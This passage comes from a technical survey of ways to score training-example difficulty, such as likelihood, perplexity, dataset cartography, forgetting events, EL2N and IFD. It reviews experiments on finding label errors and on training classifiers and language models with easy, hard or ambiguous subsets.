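This limits how far the perceptron theory can justify keeping or discarding low-likelihood responses. The "hard" responses, those with the lowest likelihood, may include facts the model lacks, errors in the dataset, and ordinary answers to open questions. Only some of these resemble an example near a boundary. Comparing each token with its alternatives helps a little, since one dominant alternative suggests an error by the model or in the dataset, whereas many equally likely alternatives suggest an open choice. But this comparison can't distinguish model errors from dataset errors, and a good answer can begin with an unusual word that has a dominant alternative.

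A preference pair restores the structure that free text lacks. With a better response $y^+$ and a worse response $y^-$ to the same prompt, there are two candidates again, and the margin is

$$m = \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

The model favours the better response when $m$ is positive, so $m = 0$ is a boundary in the ordinary sense. If the better response has a log-probability of −20 and the worse one −22, the margin is 2, and a model choosing between only these two in proportion to their probabilities would pick the better one about 88% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method for such pairs, uses a version of this margin measured against a reference model. The log-probabilities are summed over tokens, so the length problem from the previous section applies here too. A pair can have a large margin because the worse response is long, even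 if the model gives every token in it a high probability.

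## Measurement studies: how stable the scores are and what they agree with

Training the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds gives different confidence scores for almost every example. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared five seeds of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences with a blank that the model must fill with one of two options. The correlation between seeds averaged 0.75 or higher for both confidence and variability.

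Scores can change a lot between two runs even when they have a correlation of 0.75. If the scores were jointly normal with that correlation, about 23% of the examples would be in the easy half in one run and the hard half in the other. The hardest tenths from the two runs would have only about half their examples in common.

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how much difficulty scores for images vary between training runs. They trained the same small network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed eight scores for every training image, including its average loss and its area under the margin. Hard images generally varied more from run to run than easy ones. The rankings were unreliable even when the scores were averaged over five runs. From one set of five runs to another, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the length of the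 ranking, depending on the score, and 5% to 20% of the images switched halves when the ranking was split 50/50.

The eight scores still largely agreed with each other. When Kwok and colleagues averaged over all 40 runs, a single shared component accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores. A developer with a noisy ranking therefore gains more from extra runs than from switching to another formula. But few developers can afford to fine-tune a large language model five times just to score its data. A frozen model needs no repeated runs, because it always gives the same response the same probability, but the whole ranking then depends on that one model.

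### Human annotators and planted errors

A repeatable score may still not measure difficulty. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared confidence with human judgement on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose labels state whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each pair in the development set. The researchers measured agreement by checking whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, then averaging over the five. The model saw only the majority label in training. Its confidence was high where the annotators agreed, and low confidence often went with disagreement. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. The comparison omits the most disputed pairs, because the SNLI development set leaves out pairs with no majority label.

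Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested whether low confidence indicates a wrong label. They flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training set, retrained the model and recomputed the scores. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence. A linear classifier given only the confidence score separated flipped from clean examples with an F1 score of 100%, while one given only variability reached 70%.

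Finding the flipped labels was easier than finding real errors. The researchers flipped only easy examples, to avoid any that were already mislabeled. The rest of the dataset had taught the model the right answer to such examples, so a flipped label stood out. Real annotators probably make more of their mistakes on difficult items, where the model is also unsure. The test set also contained equal numbers of flipped and clean examples, whereas real datasets have far more correct labels than errors.

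The researchers then ran the same detector on the original labels and checked the results by hand, without seeing the labels or the detector's output. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. The paper describes drawing 50 items from each group, but the detector flagged only 31 items in all of WinoGrande, so the 67% is based on at most 31 examples.

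The detector also missed most of the faulty examples. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are faulty, it missed about 5,000 and found around 20. It did better on SNLI, where it flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples, and the same arithmetic suggests that it found a little over a third of the faulty ones. A very low score is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with an example, but an ordinary score doesn't show that the example is sound.

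Examples can be hard for reasons other than wrong labels. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) planted eight kinds of hardness in datasets with almost no existing errors, mainly CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They gave some images a wrong label, either at random or in a plausible way, such as labelling a car as a truck. Other images were replaced with pictures from an unrelated dataset or had noise added. Some were made unusual but still valid, for example by shifting the object partly out of the frame. The researchers then tested how well 13 scoring methods found the planted examples.

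Scores based on the model's output during training, such as confidence and the area under the margin, did best overall and were among the most stable between runs. All the methods did worse as the share of hard examples grew. Random label errors and unrelated images were much easier to find than plausible label errors and unusual but valid images. Seedat and colleagues stress that none of the methods can identify which kind of hard examples a dataset contains. This matters because a developer would normally remove a picture of a cat from a set of digits, but keep an unusual digit and perhaps collect more like it.

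### Damaged responses in fine-tuning data

All of these tests used classifiers. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, drew a data map for a language model that writes free text. Their paper is about federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without sharing their data, but for the map they trained LLaMA-2-7B on a single pool of 8,000 medical questions and answers. They had damaged half of the examples by swapping answers between questions, deleting tokens, adding noise or cutting responses short.

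The damaged examples clustered at low confidence and low variability on the map. The model gave them a low probability at the start, and that probability changed little during training, as with response C in the earlier three-checkpoint table. Higher variability was a good sign here because it meant that the model's probability for a response changed as it trained. The paper is inconsistent about whether the easier examples had high or low confidence, so the map is better evidence about the damaged half than about the intact one.

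In another test, again with half the data damaged, selecting by perplexity raised the share of intact examples from 50% to 88%. This is a good result given Seedat and colleagues' finding that detection gets harder as bad examples approach half the data. But the damage was severe, such as an answer about gum surgery attached to a question about atherosclerosis, which is much easier to spot than a subtly wrong dosage.

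Perplexity should be much worse at finding truncated responses. Cutting a response in half leaves the probabilities in the first half unchanged, so only the end-of-response marker can reveal the cut, and only if the score counts it. The fine-tuning results of Du and colleagues fit this. Selecting by perplexity raised accuracy on medical questions from 68.1% to 70.3% with swapped answers, but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.4% with truncated ones. Differences of a few points on one task are weak evidence.

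### Human-written and synthetic data

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compares maps of human-written datasets with maps of datasets that language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote for the same tasks. The tasks were rating the sentiment of a sentence, naming the emotions in a tweet, tagging each word with its part of speech, and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The researchers removed near-duplicates and trained RoBERTa on each dataset to get the scores.

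Most of the synthetic sentiment and emotion datasets were easier than the human ones, meaning RoBERTa predicted their labels correctly more often during training. The emotion data from Gemma 3 27B, the largest generator, had no hard region. In parsing, the synthetic data was harder than the human data and had no easy region. Lago and colleagues attribute this to poor data, since language models are bad at writing valid parse trees. They had to repair many of the trees, but the map looked almost the same without the repaired ones.

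We can't infer much about task difficulty from either result. In parsing, low scores probably came from bad annotations. In sentiment, the synthetic examples were easy to learn but less useful for training. RoBERTa reached 38% to 43% accuracy on human-written test sentences after training on four of the synthetic sets, compared with 58% after training on the human-written one. A dataset full of high-confidence examples may simply be repetitive or stereotyped.

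Lago and colleagues also tried to control difficulty through the prompt. One version showed the generator easy, hard and ambiguous examples and asked for more ambiguous ones, but this didn't shift the maps consistently. The differences seem to come from the generating model and the task, so a developer can't rely on asking for "hard examples" to get data that scores as hard.

### Length, format and the choice of model

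Response length affects the score even though the geometric mean corrects for the number of tokens. Suppose every token in a response has a probability of 0.95 except for one wrong number, which has 0.01. In a 4-token response, that number lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.30. In a 200-token response, the same number lowers the score only to 0.93. A long solution that is wrong because of one number can therefore outscore a short answer that is correct but slightly unusual.

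Averaging also pulls long responses toward the middle of the ranking. If token log-probabilities varied independently, averages over 400 tokens would have a tenth of the spread of averages over 4. Short responses would then be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Lago and colleagues saw a related effect in the emotion task, where an example can have several labels and the score averages over them. The averaging reduced variability so much that the usual shape of the map disappeared.

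Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, studied models that translate requests into computer programs. Because the mean token probability can hide a single unlikely token, they used the lowest token probability instead, which tracked the correctness of whole programs better. They measured the probability of the model's own output rather than a dataset response, but averaging works the same way for both. The minimum has its own length bias, since a longer response has more chances to include an unlikely token.

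Format and style can affect the score as much as content does. For example, responses in a medical dataset might end with a fixed marker and then "yes" or "no". If a response has 20 tokens, and the frozen model gives the 5 marker tokens a probability of 0.05 each and the other 15 a probability of 0.8, its score is 0.40. After a short period of fine-tuning, the model learns the marker, the probabilities of those 5 tokens rise to nearly 1, and the score becomes 0.85, even though the model has learned no medicine. If every response has the same marker, the ranking may change little. If the dataset combines several sources, the frozen model's ranking may mostly reflect differences in format.

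Du and colleagues reduce this effect by scoring each response twice, with and without its question:

$$\text{alignment} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y)$$

An odd phrase or marker is improbable in both terms, so much of its effect cancels, and the remainder measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer. In their test this measure raised the share of intact examples to 93%, compared with 88% for perplexity. It also has confounds. One sound example scored among the lowest because its question was long and complicated, which made the link to the answer hard for the model to find.

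Difficulty scores also depend on the reference model. Kwok and colleagues trained 20 copies each of several networks and tested, image by image, whether the scores differed between architectures by more than chance. For most images, they did. With most types of score, eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two families of network apart without error.

Results for text are more mixed. When Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with other models on the sentiment task, most examples kept roughly the same position on the map, but synthetic examples were more likely than human-written ones to be easy for one architecture and hard for another. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that in two datasets of requests to a digital assistant, examples on which one model had low confidence were also difficult for the others. Rankings probably transfer between models better at the extremes than in the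 middle, but a developer who scores data with one model and trains another should check how much the two models' rankings overlap on a sample.

### Why scores should come from unseen or early data

Confident learning is a method for finding label errors in classification datasets. The Cleanlab software, one of the 13 methods that Seedat and colleagues tested, implements it. For each class $j$ it computes a threshold, which is the average probability the model gives to $j$ over the set $X_j$ of examples labelled $j$:

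$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

If an example is labeled "dog" but the model's probability for "bird" exceeds the threshold for "bird", the method counts the label as a probable error. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be generally more confident about birds than about dogs.

The method needs probabilities from a model that has not trained on the example. Suppose a bird photograph has the label "dog". A model that never saw this label might give 0.90 to "bird" and 0.05 to "dog", and with a threshold of 0.80 the method flags the photograph. A large network that trains on the photograph for long enough memorizes the label and may end up giving 0.97 to "dog", which makes the mislabeled photograph look like one of the easiest examples in the dataset. Developers usually avoid this by scoring held-out data with cross-validation. They might score each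 fifth of the data with a model trained on the other four fifths, which takes about as much training as four runs on the whole dataset.

Scoring examples early in training is a substitute that needs less compute. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones, because the correct ones reinforce each other. In *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023) apply this to examples whose provisional labels are often wrong. They train a classifier for only a few epochs, then use it to pick out the examples whose labels are probably right.

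This also helps explain how Swayamdipta and colleagues could detect flipped labels with a model that had trained on them. They averaged the probability the model gave each label over six epochs, including the early ones. Suppose the model gives a flipped label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 over those epochs, and a clean label 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. By the last epoch the two are almost equal, but their averages are 0.48 and 0.90.

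Fine-tuning also raises probabilities on text outside the training set. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports an experiment with six language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for ten epochs on translation, question answering or school mathematics. After each epoch the researchers measured the average token log-probability of the model's own answers to test questions. Unlike the likelihood score of a dataset response, this measure applies to text the model wrote itself. From one epoch to the next, between 51% and 68% of the answers gained probability, depending on the model and task. The share was below 60% in 16 of the 18 model-task combinations, so the upward tendency in any one epoch was slight, but it added up over ten epochs.

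For question answering and mathematics, most gains in probability came without a better answer. With the smallest Gemma model on mathematics, 58% of answers became more probable, but only 8% became both more probable and better. Part of this gap comes from the grading, since mathematics answers are graded only as right or wrong, and the grade usually stays the same from one epoch to the next.

The scores did not all rise by the same amount during fine-tuning, and their ranking changed. In up to 19% of pairs of test questions, the order of the two probabilities flipped between epochs while the order of the answers' quality stayed the same. Similarity to the training data may partly explain this, since it had a small but statistically significant link to the model's confidence on some datasets. It was also hard to predict whether fine-tuning would make confidence match quality better or worse.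 The match got worse in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and better in 104.

Training should raise scores more for responses in the training set. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 will therefore admit more examples with each epoch, including wrong ones that the model has memorized. Scores from late checkpoints also bunch near the top, so small differences in how fast the model memorized each response can decide the ranking. A developer with only one late checkpoint would often do better to score the data again with the original model.

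### What a low score leaves open

A low likelihood score shows that the model did not expect the response. The experiments above link this to at least five different causes, and the number alone cannot separate them:

| Cause of the low score | Example | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The response is wrong | An answer swapped in from another question | A person or a stronger model checks the answer |
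| The task is ambiguous | Annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another | Several people answer independently |
| The example is rare but valid | A correct answer about an unusual disease | The score rises after training on similar examples |
| The format or style is unfamiliar | A fixed marker before the final answer | The score rises once the model knows the format, or after rewording |
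| The content is beyond the model | A correct proof that the model cannot follow | A stronger model gives it a high score |

Variability helps distinguish some of these cases. A response that starts low and rises quickly may just have an unfamiliar format, while one that stays low through several epochs is more likely to be wrong or too difficult. Variability doesn't separate wrong responses from difficult ones, which is the distinction that matters most to a developer. A correct proof that is still too difficult for the model may be among the most valuable examples in the dataset, and an incorrect proof may have the same low score at every checkpoint.

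## Training classifiers on easy, hard and ambiguous examples

Regardless of why examples score low, a developer can test whether they are worth keeping by training a model on them alone and measuring its accuracy on new data. Researchers first ran such experiments on image classifiers, using scores closely related to confidence and variability.

### Forgetting events and early-training scores

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets its training examples. A **forgetting event** happens when the network classifies an example correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. If it gets an image wrong, right, right, wrong and right over five epochs, the image has one forgetting event. An example that the network learns and never gets wrong again is "unforgettable", while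 one that it never learns counts as forgotten infinitely often. In all five runs, 31% of the training images were unforgettable on CIFAR-10, compared with 92% on MNIST.

The researchers then removed images, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 network was about as accurate without 30% of its images, and lost less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy without 35%. Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. A further experiment suggests that the unforgettable images can be removed because a network can learn most of the same things from the forgettable ones. When the researchers trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable and 5,000 forgettable images, training on the forgettable ones hardly lowered accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable ones greatly lowered accuracy on the forgettable ones.

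When Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 images at a time, the damage grew with the number of times the images had been forgotten. It shrank again for the most forgotten images, some of which were probably outliers or mislabelled.

Counting forgetting events takes a long run, since the ranking needed about 75 epochs to settle. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that works after a few epochs. Their **GraNd** score is the norm of the gradient that one example produces, averaged over networks that start from different random weights:

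$$\text{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\left\lVert \nabla_{w_t} \log\frac{1}{p_{w_t}(y \mid x)} \right\rVert$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$. The score is based on a bound showing that leaving an example out of one training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the norm of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a tiny gradient therefore has little effect at that step. An example with a large gradient may or may not have much effect, because gradients from different examples can cancel.

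By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum over classes of $(p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_w z_k$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the logit gradients are roughly perpendicular to each other and similar in length, its norm is proportional to $\lVert p - y \rVert$, the EL2N score that Sorscher and colleagues also used. Computing this score requires only the output probabilities. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an example scores 0.37 if the first class is the label and 1.07 if the second is.

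EL2N was the better guide for discarding data. Networks trained on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 matched networks trained on all of it, and about a quarter of CIFAR-100 could be discarded without losing accuracy. The very highest-scoring images were again an exception. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a sliding window that always held 40% of the images. Accuracy rose as the window moved toward harder images, but the best window left out about 500 of the hardest. With 10% of the labels randomized, the best window left out more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers kept only a very small share of top-scoring images, and they suspect this removed whole kinds of image from the training set.

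The original version of the paper reported that GraNd could rank images before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced this result to a bug in a software library, and Paul and colleagues corrected the paper. The findings about scores computed after a few epochs did reproduce.

Later work also found the drop at small sizes. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) describes it as a common problem when a large share of the data is pruned by score. On CIFAR-10, Freese and Theunissen found that with very little data left, the easiest images made a better training set than the hardest, as the perceptron theory predicts for scarce data. Some later methods therefore discard some of the hardest examples first. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) lists one such method's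 settings on CIFAR-10. The method cuts none of the hardest images when pruning half the dataset, 10% when pruning 70% or 80%, and 30% when pruning 90%.

### The dataset cartography experiments

Swayamdipta and colleagues applied this kind of test to language data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of four datasets for five or six epochs to measure each example's confidence and variability. Then they ranked the examples, kept a third, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on that third, with a newly tuned learning rate and three random seeds. They tested each model in distribution, on examples from the same dataset, and out of distribution, on examples that other people had collected separately.

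For WinoGrande, the out-of-distribution test was the older Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which has the same kind of puzzle. An easy WinoGrande item says that the speaker enjoyed a meeting but not a play, and asks which of the two was dull. These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over the seeds:

| Training data | WinoGrande (in-distribution) | WSC (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
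| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Highest confidence (easy) | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Most often forgotten | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Lowest confidence (hard) | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data gave a WinoGrande score 5.4 points higher than training on a random third, and only one point lower than training on the full dataset. Training on the easy third gave lower scores than a random third on both WinoGrande and WSC, the out-of-distribution test. The gains on WSC are less certain, because it has only 424 questions and the ambiguous third's 1.6-point lead over the full dataset amounts to about seven of them.

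The other three datasets showed the same pattern. MultiNLI has the same task as SNLI, and the out-of-distribution test for both was NLI Diagnostics, a set of hand-written pairs that target particular kinds of reasoning. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Its out-of-distribution test, Adversarial SQuAD, adds distracting sentences to the source text.

| Training data | SNLI | Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI | Diagnostics, after MultiNLI | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD |
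|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

The QNLI result is the strongest of these. On the 5,324 test items of Adversarial SQuAD, training on the ambiguous third beat training on a random third by 5.6 points and on the full dataset by 2.2. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three seeds, so differences of a point or less mean little. In-distribution accuracy on these two datasets hardly depends on the selection, since a random third comes within a point of the full data.

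*WANLI* (2022), which describes an inference dataset that people and AI built together around ambiguous examples, suggests that such examples help most on unfamiliar tests because they contain fewer misleading shortcuts. For example, if most SNLI pairs with the word "nobody" in the second sentence are contradictions, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, which works on SNLI but fails elsewhere. The pairs that break this rule take longer to learn, so the model's probability for their labels changes a lot between epochs, and selecting for variability would collect them.

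### Failure at small sizes

Swayamdipta and colleagues next varied the share of ambiguous WinoGrande examples they kept. The model trained well when they kept 25% or more, but at 17% or less it stayed at chance (about 50% accuracy on this two-option task), even when restarted with other random seeds. Large models often fail like this on small datasets. But the model could learn from random subsets of the same sizes until they shrank to 1%, so size alone was not the cause.

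The model failed to learn from the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, about 6,900 examples, until the researchers replaced a tenth of them with easy ones. It then beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size when tested on WinoGrande. Replacing many more lowered accuracy. On WSC, the mixtures only matched the random subset or did worse, so ambiguous data no longer had an out-of-distribution advantage at this training set size. The researchers left the best mixture for small training sets as an open problem.

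*Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022) reports a small re-run on SNLI in which hard examples gave much worse results. It trained one model per subset using DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. Test accuracy was 89.8% with all the data, 88.9% with the ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third and 82.9% with the easy third. The hard third gave only 58.6%, compared with 91.8% for RoBERTa-large. Every mixture that included hard examples also did poorly. Half hard and half ambiguous gave 40.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, while half easy and half ambiguous gave 88.1%.

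Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect mislabelled pairs. Selecting examples by low confidence may also reverse useful patterns. If "nobody" marks a contradiction nine times out of ten, the tenth case gets a low confidence score and ends up in the hard subset. Within that subset, the word may then suggest that a pair is not a contradiction, and a model trained only on those examples learns the opposite of the general rule. This doesn't explain why RoBERTa-large was unaffected. The two experiments differ in model size and perhaps in how carefully the researchers tuned the training, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

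### Hard examples and new combinations

The best results for hard examples come from data with no labelling errors. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) studied whether models can combine familiar parts in new ways. The models turned questions about films and people into database queries in the CFQ dataset, and English sentences into logical formulas in COGS. Programs generated both datasets, so the answers are correct by construction. The models had no pretraining, and an answer counted as right only if every token matched.

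These tasks have no single label, so the researchers needed a confidence score for whole sequences. They compared the likelihood score (the geometric mean of the token probabilities), the ordinary mean of the token probabilities, and BLEU, which measures the overlap between the model's own output and the correct one. The likelihood score usually picked the best hard subsets. With it, they got these accuracies, in percent:

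| Training data | CFQ, a third | CFQ, a half | COGS, a third | COGS, a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12.2 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous | 17.7 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Hard | 36.6 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| Random | 34.0 | 35.2 | 18.7 | 30.2 |
| All examples | 38.7 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 36.8 |

Hard examples beat a random subset every time, and on COGS they beat the full dataset by about 11 points at both sizes. The COGS figures are noisy. Training on all the examples gave 42.5% in one set of runs and 36.8% in the other, with a standard deviation of around seven points between runs. But the gap between hard and easy examples is far too large to be noise.

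The ambiguous examples, the best group in the cartography experiments, did badly here. The scoring formula was part of the reason, because on COGS the ambiguous third reached 20.3% with the ordinary mean and 26.7% with BLEU. The hard third was still well ahead under all three scores.

Hard examples are longer, which explains part of their advantage. An easy COGS sentence says that Emma drew a cake, while a hard one says that James gave a lion a cake in the fridge. Outputs in the hard third of COGS averaged 57 tokens, compared with 44 for a random third and 34 for the easy third, so the hard subset gave the model about 30% more tokens to learn from than the random one. But length can't explain all of the advantage. On CFQ, the model trained on hard examples improved mainly on test questions of average or below-average length. On COGS, it got better at using familiar words in new roles. For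 example, its accuracy on active uses of verbs it had seen only in the passive rose from 40% to 72%. It hardly improved at nesting phrases more deeply than in training.

İnce and colleagues repeated the test on human-written requests to a digital assistant. On one version of the task, training on a half chosen for difficulty scored 16.8%, compared with 15.6% for the full dataset and 5.9% for a random half. On another version, the scores were 4.5%, 4.2% and 0.4%. The groups ranked in the same order as before, but the gain over the full dataset had shrunk to 1.2 points or less.

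They also tried a curriculum, which reorders the examples without removing any. Starting with the hard examples gave better final accuracy than the conventional easy-first order, which was often worse than no curriculum. A curriculum shows its first examples more often than its last, so the researchers think hard-first training works mostly by giving the model more practice on hard examples.

### Romanian inference data

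Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, got nearly the opposite result on data with noisier labels. RoNLI contains about 58,000 training pairs of neighbouring sentences from the Romanian Wikipedia. A program labelled each pair by the phrase that linked the sentences ("in contrast", "in other words", "therefore", or none), then deleted the phrase. Three annotators labelled the 3,000 test pairs by hand. The training set has 28,500 neutral pairs and 25,722 reasoning pairs, but only 2,592 contrastive and 1,300 entailment pairs.

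The researchers fine-tuned a Romanian version of BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, and repeated examples from the rare classes to balance the classes. For each model, the table gives micro F1, which equals accuracy here, and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Training data or order | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
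| All examples, usual order | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Easy third | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Hard third | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Curriculum: easy, then ambiguous, then hard | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Curriculum by a combined score | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Combined score, all classes at every stage | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The model trained on the hard third labelled almost everything as reasoning and recognized almost none of the neutral pairs, although neutral was the most common class in the test. The neutral pairs in the hard third are the ones the original model kept misclassifying, so a model can learn little from them about ordinary neutral pairs. Training on the ambiguous third matched the accuracy of training on the full data, but the researchers did not train on a random third, so it isn't clear that selecting by variability helped.

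Much of the trouble comes from how unevenly the classes were split among the groups. All the contrastive and entailment pairs were in the hard third, so a model that starts with easy examples trains on only two of the four classes at first.

Poesina and colleagues changed the curriculum in two ways. The three groups overlapped and left some examples out, so they replaced them with one difficulty score that uses both confidence $c$ and variability $v$:

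$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} 1 - c + v & \text{if } c > 0.5 \\ 3 - c - v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Responses A, B and C from the checkpoint table in the first section would score 0.24, 0.60 and 2.78, which puts the easy one first, the ambiguous one second and the hard one last. The researchers also included every class in each stage of the curriculum. Together the changes raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 and macro F1 from 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.73 and 0.56 for a model trained on all the examples in the usual order. The final curriculum was significantly better than ordinary training in statistical tests, but the macro score is fragile because half of it depends on only 170 test pairs from the two rare classes. On SciNLI, a balanced dataset of English sentence pairs from research articles, the same curriculum gave 75.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training.

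### Output type, model size and cost

Most of these models pick one label from a short list. Lago and colleagues extend the map to tasks with several labels per input by averaging over the labels. İnce and colleagues used the tasks closest to free text, but each input still has one correct output. Their models were tiny, with 685,000 parameters for CFQ and 9.3 million for COGS, and started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning a large language model starts from a model that already handles most of the task.

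The map needs a full training run, but some methods partly reduce the computation. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a run they stopped early correlates well with variability from a complete one. Toneva and colleagues ranked images with a network that trains in two hours, then used the ranking to remove 30% of the data for a network that takes eight hours, which still did nearly as well. EL2N saves less computation than it seems to, because Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten networks, as scores from a single network worked less well. In Freese and Theunissen's set-up, training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs, as many as one complete run for counting forgetting events.

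A general rule is hard to find mainly because the hard region contains different kinds of examples in different datasets. In SNLI it includes many wrong labels. In WinoGrande it is much sparser, perhaps because people had checked the labels carefully. In CFQ and COGS it contains long, correct examples, and in RoNLI it contains two entire classes. In *Smart Cuts*, a study of detecting security flaws in code, Lan et al. (2025) remove hard examples because they consider many of them noisy or mislabelled.

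## Fine-tuning language models on low, middle and high perplexity examples

In most of the classifier experiments, the correct output was a single label. Language models learning to solve problems or follow instructions train on longer responses, which researchers often rank by perplexity. This practice comes from pretraining, where Marion and colleagues pruned text by perplexity in 2023. Ankner and colleagues later showed that a small model can rank the text used to train a larger one, and that keeping text of either middle or high perplexity can help.

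A fine-tuning example also has a prompt, which changes how predictable the response is. Li and colleagues used this to define the **instruction-following difficulty** (IFD) score. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, give it as the perplexity of the response after the prompt, divided by its perplexity without the prompt. With $s$ as the likelihood score, that is

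$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = \frac{s(y)}{s(y \mid x)}$$

If a response scores 0.40 by itself and 0.80 after its prompt, its IFD is 0.5. If the prompt raises the score only to 0.44, the IFD is 0.91. An IFD above 1 means the prompt makes the response less predictable, which suggests that the two don't belong together. Developers who use IFD discard examples above 1 and keep the highest of the rest.

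Du and colleagues did nearly the reverse with their medical data. Their alignment measure makes the same comparison with the opposite sign, and they kept the responses whose predictability improved most when the model saw the question. But they had damaged half of their examples, so a weak link between question and answer often meant that the answer had been swapped. In a mostly sound dataset, a weak link may instead mean that the instruction is demanding.

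Jia and colleagues tested IFD by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions with responses written by an older language model. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 47.4% with all the data, 55.2% with the 5% of examples that ranked highest by IFD, and 57.8% with the 5% that had the longest responses. On two other instruction datasets, selecting by IFD and selecting by length gave accuracies within 0.6 points of each other. The comparison doesn't include a random 5%, so part of the gain over the full dataset may come from training less on noisy data. The IFD ranking also changed quickly, and after one epoch 55% of the examples in the top 5% were new.

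### Perplexity and the selection budget in mathematics

Zhang and Gross included random subsets in PPL-Factory, which they published in July 2026. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions. GSM8K has 7,473 school word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. For MATH, they used 12,000 competition problems for training and 500 others for testing.

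A GSM8K solution may have a hundred tokens of reasoning and a final answer of one or two tokens, so the answer hardly affects an average over the whole response. That is why PPL-Factory scores the two parts separately. It standardizes each part's average of $-\log p$ by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then combines them:

$$s_{\text{combined}} = \tilde{s}_{\text{reason}} + 0.5\,\tilde{s}_{\text{answer}}$$

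Suppose a solution's reasoning is one standard deviation harder to predict than average and its answer is one standard deviation easier. The combined score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the example ranks as slightly harder than average.

Which examples to select depends on how much of the data the developer keeps. A developer who keeps 60% to 90% takes the easiest examples, which removes the hardest and perhaps noisiest ones. One who keeps less takes examples from the middle of the difficulty ranking, and one who keeps very little samples at random from a band around the middle. To keep 10% of GSM8K, or 747 examples, the developer samples half of a band of about 1,494.

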